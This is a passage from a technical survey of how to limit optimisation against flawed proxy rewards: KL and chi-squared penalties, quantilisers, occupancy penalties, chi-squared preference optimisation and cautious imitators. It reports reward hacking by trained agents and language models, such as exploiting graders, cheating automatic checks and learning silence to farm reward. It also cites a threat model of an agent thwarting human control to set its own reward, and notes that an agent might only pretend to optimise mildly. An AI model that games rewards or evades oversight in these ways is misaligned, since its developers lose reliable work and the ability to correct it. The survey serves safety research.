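If the errors follow a power law, raising the threshold makes true quality matter less, because nearly every response that passes does so through one enormous error. High scores come increasingly from good responses if the errors are normally distributed, because even slightly larger errors are then much rarer.

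The theorem on failure requires slightly more than a heavy-tailed error. The sum of two independent errors must be about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value. V must also have a much lighter tail than X. Under these conditions, the average true utility of the selected responses returns to its average under π₀ as t grows. The theorem on success requires Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) to approach zero as t grows, which excludes exponential distributions. If this condition holds and V has no upper limit, the average true utility grows without limit.

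Best-of-n sampling from artificial distributions, with n between 1 and 65,536, gave similar results. In most of these tests, true utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the proxy was quite good in ordinary cases. With normal errors, true utility kept rising as n increased. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws in five of six cases, then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, true utility never rose clearly above zero.

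*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" for a return to the starting point, which may sound too strong. In a reply to readers, the researchers compare this outcome to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill completely but doesn't become much worse than random. They assumed independence on purpose, because others had already shown that optimisation can do harm when two goals compete.

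Light tails are not enough if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of V, yet the highest scores all come from responses in that range. The average true utility of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as they say, because selection still favours the top of the range. If instead only responses with V below −1 have errors, average true utility approaches −1, which is below the average under π₀.

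### The tails of real reward models

To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier was a possible sign of a tail heavier than exponential. The Hill estimator, which estimates a power law's exponent from the largest values in a sample, gave results consistent with a light tail. The scores for Llama's texts matter more, because a developer would use a language model as π₀, not random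 tokens.

Random sampling can't reveal much about responses rarer than about 1 in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses. Llama would write this text with a probability of about e^(−1,340). Producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection of high-scoring responses would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

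This is reasonable evidence that neither model has an easily exploited heavy tail, but it isn't proof, since a stronger search might find higher scores. The measurements also cover the proxy score and not its error, although a light-tailed score with a heavy-tailed error would be an unusual coincidence. A model with a limit on text length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they behave that way over the range that training can reach.

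Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true reward falls under heavy optimisation. If their reward models also had light tails, the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, though they don't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's models. They argue that in either case the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

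### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

For any quantity f, the change in its average between π₀ and π is

average of (π/π₀ − 1) × (f − μ), taken under π₀

where μ is the average of f under π₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the first factor is the chi-squared divergence, and that of the second is the variance of f. Therefore

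change in average f ≤ √(χ²(π‖π₀) × variance of f under π₀)

In the power-law example, the variance of the score is 0.75, so raising the average by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. The construction that made the KL divergence vanish has a far larger chi-squared divergence, which increases as t grows.

In the running example, a quantiliser with q = 1/16 makes 64 plans 16 times as likely and never chooses the others. Its chi-squared divergence is 16²/16 − 1 = 15. The hidden cost has a standard deviation of 31.2 under π₀, so capping the divergence at 15 limits the rise in the average hidden cost to √15 × 31.2 = 121. An optimiser can reach this limit by choosing the faulty plan 12.2 per cent of the time and otherwise choosing uniformly among the other plans.

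The table below shows the highest possible expected losses. A budget of b bits allows a density ratio of 2^b, a chi-squared divergence of 2^b − 1 or a KL divergence of b bits.

| Budget | Density-ratio cap | Chi-squared cap | KL cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2.0 | 32 | 164 |
| 2 bits | 3.9 | 55 | 286 |
| 4 bits | 15.6 | 122 | 500 |
| 6 bits | 62.5 | 249 | 689 |

The caps differ more for rarer events. Under a chi-squared cap, the probability of a rare event can reach at most about √(χ² × its probability under π₀), so an event that is 100 times rarer under π₀ has a limit 10 times lower. At 4 bits, an event that π₀ produces once in a million cases can happen up to 0.4 per cent of the time under the chi-squared cap, about 24 per cent under the KL cap and 0.0016 per cent under the density-ratio cap.

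### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the chi-squared bound to relate a proxy's quality to the limit needed when optimising it. The paper first defines reward hacking. Counting every fall in true reward would be too broad, because that would include maximising the exact opposite of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy.

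They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely but left the cars behind them stuck on the ramps indefinitely.

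Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy and true reward, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations under the base policy. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²))

To prove this, we express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so the chi-squared bound limits how far its average can rise. Rearranging this limit gives the result.

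For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a rise of 0.9 standard deviations in the proxy guarantees a rise of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations in the true reward. The bound suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus σ_U √(1 − r²) × √χ², a penalty that is heavier when r is lower. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and objective.

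If the proxy scores in the running example are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the single faulty plan reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.66. For a quantiliser with q = 1/2, the bound guarantees that average true utility rises by at least 7, and it actually rises by 24. For q = 1/16, the bound guarantees no rise, although true utility still rises by about 32. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r below 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In those environments, a designer who follows the bound can avoid reward hacking only by keeping the base policy.

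A more practical problem is that the designer has to know r. A designer who compared U and V on 100 random plans would miss the faulty one about nine times in ten. The two scores would then match perfectly, giving an estimate of r = 1 and a penalty of zero, and the optimiser would choose the faulty plan every time.

### Limiting the states an agent reaches

The divergence in this bound compares two policies' occupancy measures, which are the weighted shares of time each policy spends taking each action in each state. Kosoy used similar shares for quantilal policies, but did not count each action in each state separately. Kosoy limited the largest ratio between the shares, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratios.

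Developers more often compare the action distributions, which describe what each policy would do in a given state. These can be nearly identical even when the policies spend their time in very different states. Suppose an agent nearly always starts in a good state and may move to a bad one, from which it can't return. Each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. Under the base policy, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, so it spends half its weighted time in each state. Under a new policy with a 2 per cent chance of moving, it spends two-thirds of its weighted time in the bad state, although the action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats.

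Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove a general result about penalties based on KL, chi-squared and related divergences between action distributions. However steeply such a penalty rises with the divergence, there is an environment in which a policy improves its penalised proxy score while lowering the true reward.

The distinction doesn't matter for a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, because its choices don't affect which prompt it receives. It matters when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its early actions change the situations it faces later.

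### Tests against KL penalties

An agent can compute its action probabilities directly, but not its occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, which they use to reduce the reward for unusual states and actions. They train the two networks in turn, so the penalty only approximates the one in the theorem.

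They compared the methods in five environments. Besides the traffic simulation, these were:

- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetic patients, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of their health.
- Language model: a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
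- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and unrestricted training led to reward hacking. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. For occupancy penalties, it shows the better of two versions, one that compares only states and one that compares states and actions. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

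| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
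| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

In all four environments where the two changes can be compared, replacing a KL penalty on actions with a KL penalty on occupancy helped more than replacing it with a chi-squared penalty on actions. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, penalties on actions barely improved on the base policy, while penalties on occupancy clearly did. Results also depended on the version of occupancy used. In the traffic simulation, the chi-squared penalty on state occupancy alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

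The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. KL did better in the pandemic simulation, and chi-squared's lead with the language model was 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Chi-squared did tend to work over a wider range of penalty strengths. That is an advantage because the experimenters picked the best strength using the true reward, which a designer can't normally do.

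### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to direct alignment, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), inverts the exponential rule. If a policy π is optimal under a KL penalty of weight w, the reward of each response equals w log(π/π₀) plus a constant. DPO uses this expression as the reward and adjusts π until the rewards predict which responses people preferred.

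Their method, χPO, changes one line. With z = π/π₀, it replaces

log z with z + log z

The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone could reduce some responses to zero probability, and the reward could then no longer be worked out from the policy.

The new term greatly reduces how common a response can become. If rewards differ by at most R, the density ratio is at most e^(R/w) under a KL penalty, but about 1 + R/w under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and w = 0.1, these bounds are about 22,000 and 11.

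An example from the paper has four possible responses. A safe response has a base probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses have base probabilities of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About one time in seven, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner can't tell which of them has the reward of 1 and may pick the wrong one.

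With n = 1,000 and w = 0.072, a DPO policy that guesses wrong returns the worthless response about half the time, compared with about 0.4 per cent for the χPO policy. A larger w makes DPO safer but also makes it return the fourth response more often. At the best weight for each method, DPO earns about 0.03 less than always giving the safe response, and χPO about 0.003 less.

The general guarantee bounds how far χPO's policy can fall short of any other policy π\* in true reward. Up to constants and a term for the size of the model class, the shortfall is at most √(C/n), where C is the average coverage of π\*, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence from π₀. DPO's shortfall can instead depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

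Chi-squared divergence is useful because it bounds a reward model's error under π in terms of its error under π₀. If the model's root-mean-square error is ε under π₀, its average absolute error under π is at most ε√(1 + χ²). With an error of 0.1 and a divergence of 15, the bound is 0.4.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. Rewards must lie in a fixed range, people's preferences must follow a standard statistical model, and the model class must contain the optimal policy. The constants also grow like e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best penalty weight depends on the coverage of π\*, which the developer doesn't know. Huang, Zhan and colleagues offer a weight that doesn't require knowing it, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

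### What finite variance leaves out

If the variance of the proxy error under π₀ is infinite, a chi-squared limit fails just as a KL limit does. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, for any x above 1. Its average is 3, but its variance is infinite. For large t, raising the chance of an error above t to 10/t increases the average by about 30, with a chi-squared divergence of about 100/√t. This divergence is 0.1 when t is a million and 0.001 when t is ten billion. A density-ratio cap still works, because it requires only that the average error under π₀ be finite. With a cap of 16, the average error can't exceed 48.

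A finite variance can also be too large for a chi-squared limit to be useful. Suppose π₀ causes a loss of a billion units once in a trillion cases. The average loss is only 0.001, but the standard deviation is 1,000. With a chi-squared cap of 15, the average loss could rise to about 3,900, whereas a quantiliser with q = 1/16 would keep it to at most 0.016. A designer would be very unlikely to see such a loss in testing, so would probably estimate the variance as zero.

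## Staying close to a learned imitation of human behaviour

Nobody knows the probability with which a person would write each possible reply, so a designer who wants π₀ to be human behaviour trains a model to imitate people and measures departures from that model instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit can then fail to protect against extreme behaviour. They prove that an ideal imitator gives some extreme behaviour enough probability for an optimiser to adopt it with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if no person would ever behave that way.

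### The gap between people and a prediction of them

Let τ be the behaviour of the people the designer trusts. Training an imitator π₀ makes KL(τ‖π₀) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever those people do. A KL limit on the optimised policy π keeps KL(π‖π₀) small. The designer's goal is a small KL(π‖τ), but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

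In the running example, suppose people never choose the faulty plan and choose evenly among the other 1,023, while the imitator gives all 1,024 plans the same probability. KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.0014 bits, so the imitator would look almost perfect in any test of its predictions. But an optimiser with a 4-bit KL budget, measured from the imitator, can choose the faulty plan about half the time. If π₀ were the people's distribution, every finite budget would rule the faulty plan out, because any policy that sometimes chooses it has infinite KL divergence from that distribution.

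### What an imitator cannot rule out

A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how people choose their actions and gives each a weight. After each observed action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose an imitator has two hypotheses about a driver. One is that the driver always drives carefully. The other is that the driver does so until a traffic light turns purple, then accelerates. Both predict the same actions until a purple light appears, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value however much ordinary driving data the imitator sees.

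The starting weights therefore matter a great deal. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s that no computer can carry out exactly. It covers every hypothesis that a program can express, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the exception for purple lights adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. An exception with a simpler trigger or response would add fewer bits, so its hypothesis would start with more weight.

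### The theorem

In the formal setting, an agent alternates between actions and observations. Trusted people took the first k actions, and the agent takes the rest. A utility function U assigns a score between 0 and 1 to the whole history up to step m. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, under whichever observations make the divergence largest. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x.

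The theorem assumes that π₀ is the Solomonoff imitator, that a predictor of the same kind supplies the agent's expectations about the world, and that some event E happens for the first time at step t. Let v be any number below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve from then on. There is then a policy π with an expected utility above v and

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vp) + d bits

Here p is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that doesn't depend on U, E, t or m. The published statement divides the sum by log 2, but the proof supports this tighter version. Writing Δ for the whole sum, the proof goes as follows:

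1. Write a program, π\*, that searches through possible policies until it finds one with an expected utility above v. It needs U and the product vp, which tells it when to stop.
2. Take any hypothesis h about the people. Construct a second hypothesis, h′, that follows h until E has happened and then runs π\*. This adds at most Δ bits to the program.
3. The starting weight of h′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of h. They make the same predictions until E happens, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.
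4. Every hypothesis has such a counterpart, so together the counterparts hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it. The logarithm of the ratio never exceeds Δ bits, so neither does its average.

An optimal optimiser with a KL budget above Δ bits must therefore have an expected utility above v. The last step also bounds the density ratio, so a quantiliser with a budget of Δ bits, applied to the whole sequence, would achieve this too.

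Cohen and colleagues take the claim that near-maximal utility is harmful from earlier work, and the theorem doesn't prove it. Their example is an agent that could secure the highest reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting the reward itself. If U just adds up rewards, K(U) is very small. As with limits on output, an instruction to search for the best plan can be much shorter than the plan.

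More training data barely helps, because k doesn't appear in the bound. The agent can imitate people until something both simple and new happens, and only then use its allowed divergence from the imitation. More data only stops the simplest events from being new. But reaching step 2³⁰, about a billion, is a new event, and describing it takes little more than the 5 bits or so needed to write the number 30. Reaching step 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, takes less than one bit more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event could lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, though, so the result is weaker for an agent that runs only briefly.

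Some other measures of departure do worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A cap of 0.1 on this distance would let an optimiser choose the faulty plan 10 per cent of the time even if π₀ were a perfect model of people who never choose it. A KL limit would at least prevent this, because it rules out any action to which π₀ gives zero probability.

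### A one-off cost in a long episode

When an optimiser switches to a simple behaviour, its KL divergence from the imitator stays bounded however long the episode is. Suppose people in some new situation would do X half the time at each step, independently. The imitator assigns nearly all its weight to this hypothesis, but assigns 2^(−20) to the hypothesis that they would do X every time. If an optimiser then does X at every step, its total divergence from the imitator is at most 20 bits.

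| Steps | Total KL from the imitator | Average per step | Total KL from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 bits | 1.00 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | 19.0 bits | 0.95 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 20.0 bits | 0.20 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 20.0 bits | 0.02 bits | 1,000 bits |

At first, each X adds about one bit to the total. After about 20 in a row, the imitator assigns a high probability to another X, so each further one adds almost nothing. The total never exceeds 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Over 1,000 steps, an average limit of 0.02 bits per step therefore allows behaviour that people would show once in 2^1,000 attempts, so a developer has to set the limit for the whole episode.

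### The silent teacher

To see whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. Their agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. A small classifier rates how positive each student reply is, from 0 to 1, and this rating is the agent's reward. Each episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. The unmodified Mixtral model also serves as π₀.

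They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but struggled to find a suitable weight. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they designed a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, which chooses how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. The final budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

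With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, and so for more rewards, and the policy made room for still more by switching from double to single line spacing. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of the budget trying to establish the same pattern.

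GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the policy with the larger budget.

| Policies compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

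Further training on 512-token episodes, with the same total KL budgets, halved the average KL per token. Empty turns remained about as common with the 10-nat budget and became more common with the 20-nat budget, as the theory would suggest.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy is further from human conversation than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if π₀ produces it in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) cases. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They didn't measure how often such transcripts occur in the training data, so this is a guess. The figure of 22,000 also applies only roughly, because the 10-nat policy wasn't silent all the time.

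The experiment also had few runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned to earn much less reward. The experiment does show that a simple, unhelpful habit can fit within a tight budget, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that asks for help

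The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks its hypotheses from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

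Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, never takes C on its own initiative, and asks for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case it never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so for any policy π

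KL(π‖π₀) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

Any limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people. In the example with repeated X, the cautious imitator gives X a probability of at most 1/2 at every step, so repeating X for 1,000 steps uses at least 1,000 bits of the optimiser's budget. An optimiser limited in this way must be able to decline to act and ask for help, because in an unfamiliar situation no policy may fit within its budget.

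In a simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator that could ask for help learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

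The general guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so requests become rarer but may never stop. In the restaurant example, if all hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice. The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be among the imitator's hypotheses, which is unrealistic when the imitator is learning from a human being, and the designer has to choose α without knowing the true hypothesis's starting weight.

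Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their remedy. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. But they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

Later theory has weakened some of these requirements. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking can both approach zero. The agent doesn't need to see the same state twice, but what it learns in one state must apply approximately to similar ones. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on the average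 shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the bound about 32-fold when n is 1 but less than twofold when n is 10.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of plausible hypotheses to bound the probability that an action causes harm. The set contains the true hypothesis with high probability, and when it does, the highest risk estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

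### Whether language models resemble the ideal imitator

Language models learn by minimising the same divergence, KL(τ‖π₀), that a Bayesian imitator keeps small. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But the proof needs a hypothesis that runs a search of unlimited length, and a network does only limited computation for each token. A network can represent a habit such as silence much more easily than a search for the best way to seize control. Reinforcement learning must also find the policy, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the model and training in their experiment were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. They expect the problem to become more relevant as imitators account more carefully for their own uncertainty.

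On LessWrong, readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper disagreed about whether imitation is the weak point. One argued that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, since people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. I find the reply a persuasive explanation of why developers want to go beyond imitation, but it also describes the situations where π₀ is least reliable.

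A third reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, so that the behaviour has to look normal at both scales. Nobody in the discussion had tested this. A reply to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on the same site, gives a reason to try it. The commenter thinks the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still cheat in fluent prose. This is an intuition, but it fits the way KL divergence adds up, since choosing an unusual plan may add only a few bits once, and the model can then carry out the plan in ordinary sentences.

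### Human behaviour and later experiments

As with quantilisers, an optimiser can make the demonstrators' rare mistakes common even if π₀ models the demonstrators perfectly. The cautious imitator doesn't change this, because it only makes the limit as strict as one measured from the demonstrators themselves. It protects completely only against things they never do.

Imitation without an optimiser avoids this amplification. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that it probably wouldn't. Their argument doesn't cover a system that also maximises a reward.

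A KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that training would otherwise remove. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the base model sometimes produces bad outputs, the best policy under the penalty does too. Its argument implies that making those outputs rarer than they are under that policy must lower the penalised score.

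*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar effect in training with automatic checks, where the checks accept some correct answers and some that cheat. In one setting, training by itself reduced the share of cheating answers. Raising the weight of the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent, because the penalty held the policy to the base model's mix of correct and cheating answers. The penalty helps only when that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

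In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty to act as a programmer exploited its grader 49.8 per cent of the time, and 53.6 per cent of the time when its instructions prohibited this. A strong enough penalty reduced the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so training lost most of its benefit.

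## Setting the limit by how reliable the proxy is

Designers have to choose a number for each of these limits, such as q, a penalty weight or a count of draws. The best choice depends on the hidden loss, which they seldom know. They may still be able to measure how wrong the proxy is in ordinary cases, and a reliable proxy should justify a looser limit than a poor one.

### Choosing q from measured errors

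*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes calculating q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the kind it learned from. A designer could get such a bound by sampling actions from π₀, having people assess each carefully, and comparing their assessments with the proxy scores.

Suppose this shows that the average size of the error, |U − V|, is at most k under π₀. A quantiliser can increase that average by a factor of at most 1/q, so

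average V ≥ average U − k/q

If the proxy scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the best fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q. The guarantee is then 100 − 50q − k/q, which is highest at

q = √(k/50)

For k = 1, the best q is 0.14, which is a budget of 2.8 bits. Average true utility is then at least 85.9. In general, the best budget is ½ log₂(50/k) bits, so each extra bit requires an average error four times smaller. If k is 50 or more, the agent should follow π₀.

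Suppose a faulty plan always loses 1,000 and the designer doesn't know what share of plans is faulty. If the designer tests m plans drawn from π₀ and all are sound, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of faulty plans is at most about 3/m.

| Tests without a fault | Upper limit on average loss | Best q | Budget | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.4 bits | 22.5 |
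| 300 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.2 bits | 55.3 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.8 bits | 85.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 4.5 bits | 95.5 |

Each extra bit requires four times as many tests. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling allowed an extra bit for each doubling of the data, but it assumed an ideal proxy, while this limit covers the worst case. The table also depends on knowing that no fault can cause a loss greater than 1,000. If a fault might cause a loss of a billion, 30,000 clean tests would not justify any budget.

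A designer without spare test cases could use a bound from learning theory, but such bounds are often loose. Gillen cites one that puts a digit classifier's error rate at no more than about 16 per cent, though the estimated rate is 1.8 per cent. Overestimating k ninefold in this way would reduce the budget by 1.6 bits.

### Allowing for uneven errors

Gillen's full proposal gives the agent a probability distribution over each plan's true utility instead of a single score. The distribution is narrow where people have supplied many examples and wide elsewhere. The generalisation bound then limits how improbable the true utilities are under these distributions:

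average of −log φ(V(a)) under π₀ ≤ B

Here φ is the probability density that the agent assigns to the plan's true utility. Adding a constant makes the quantity non-negative, so by the quantiliser argument its average under π is at most 1/q times the limit under π₀. The agent chooses the π with the best worst case over all true utility functions that satisfy this limit.

A simplified version shows the effect. Let s(a) be the typical size of the error that the agent expects for plan a, and suppose tests show that (U − V)²/s² averages at most 1 under π₀. Its average under π is then at most 1/q, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

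average V ≥ average U − √(average s² / q)

with all three averages taken under π.

Suppose the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, and s is 40 for plans that score above 95 and 5 for the rest. The best quantiliser has q at about 0.42 and guarantees an average true utility of 56. The guarantee rises to 75 if the agent leaves out the plans above 95 and samples from the next 14 per cent, so the best rule here is not a quantiliser.

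One commenter pointed out that the best rule still has a simple form, which is to pick some subset of plans and sample from it in the same proportions as π₀. Gillen agreed and said this explained his numerical results. He compared the rule to quantilising on a cautious estimate of each plan's utility.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on the post objected that almost any method of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case. For example, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality implies that a KL penalty maximises the guaranteed true utility if the designer can bound the average of e^(β(U−V)) under π₀. Proving that a rule has the best worst case therefore means little until one knows which worst case matters. Gillen accepted this but argued that his bound has an intuitive meaning and that a designer can determine it without guessing. That is a fair point in its favour, since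 ordinary testing can't reliably estimate the average of e^(β(U−V)), nearly all of which may come from a few huge errors.

Another commenter said that the method limits the harm from Goodhart's curse without removing it, and that people would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation. Each increase would do little extra damage, so they might not notice they had gone too far until it was too late. Gillen replied that theory sets his q, which he hoped would make people less inclined to adjust it. He also conceded that his method would limit an agent's capabilities, and that people would be tempted to bypass this limit. With human behaviour as π₀, he compares a quantiliser with q = 0.001 very roughly to the best person in a thousand.

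Gillen wants an agent to build long plans in parts while still applying the limit to the whole plan. A commenter doubted that real plans divide cleanly into parts. Gillen suggested using an approximate division to generate candidate plans and then rejecting some of them to restore the correct probabilities, but he hadn't yet worked on this.

The hardest problem, which Gillen lists himself, is that people can only supply data on outcomes they can judge, and a generalisation bound gives no useful information about situations that never occur under π₀. An agent trained to optimise mildly might also only pretend to do so.

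### Whether correct beliefs make a limit unnecessary

An agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's errors needs no limit, because it can use Bayesian adjustment, which Smith and Winkler recommend. It chooses the action with the highest average V, given everything it has observed.

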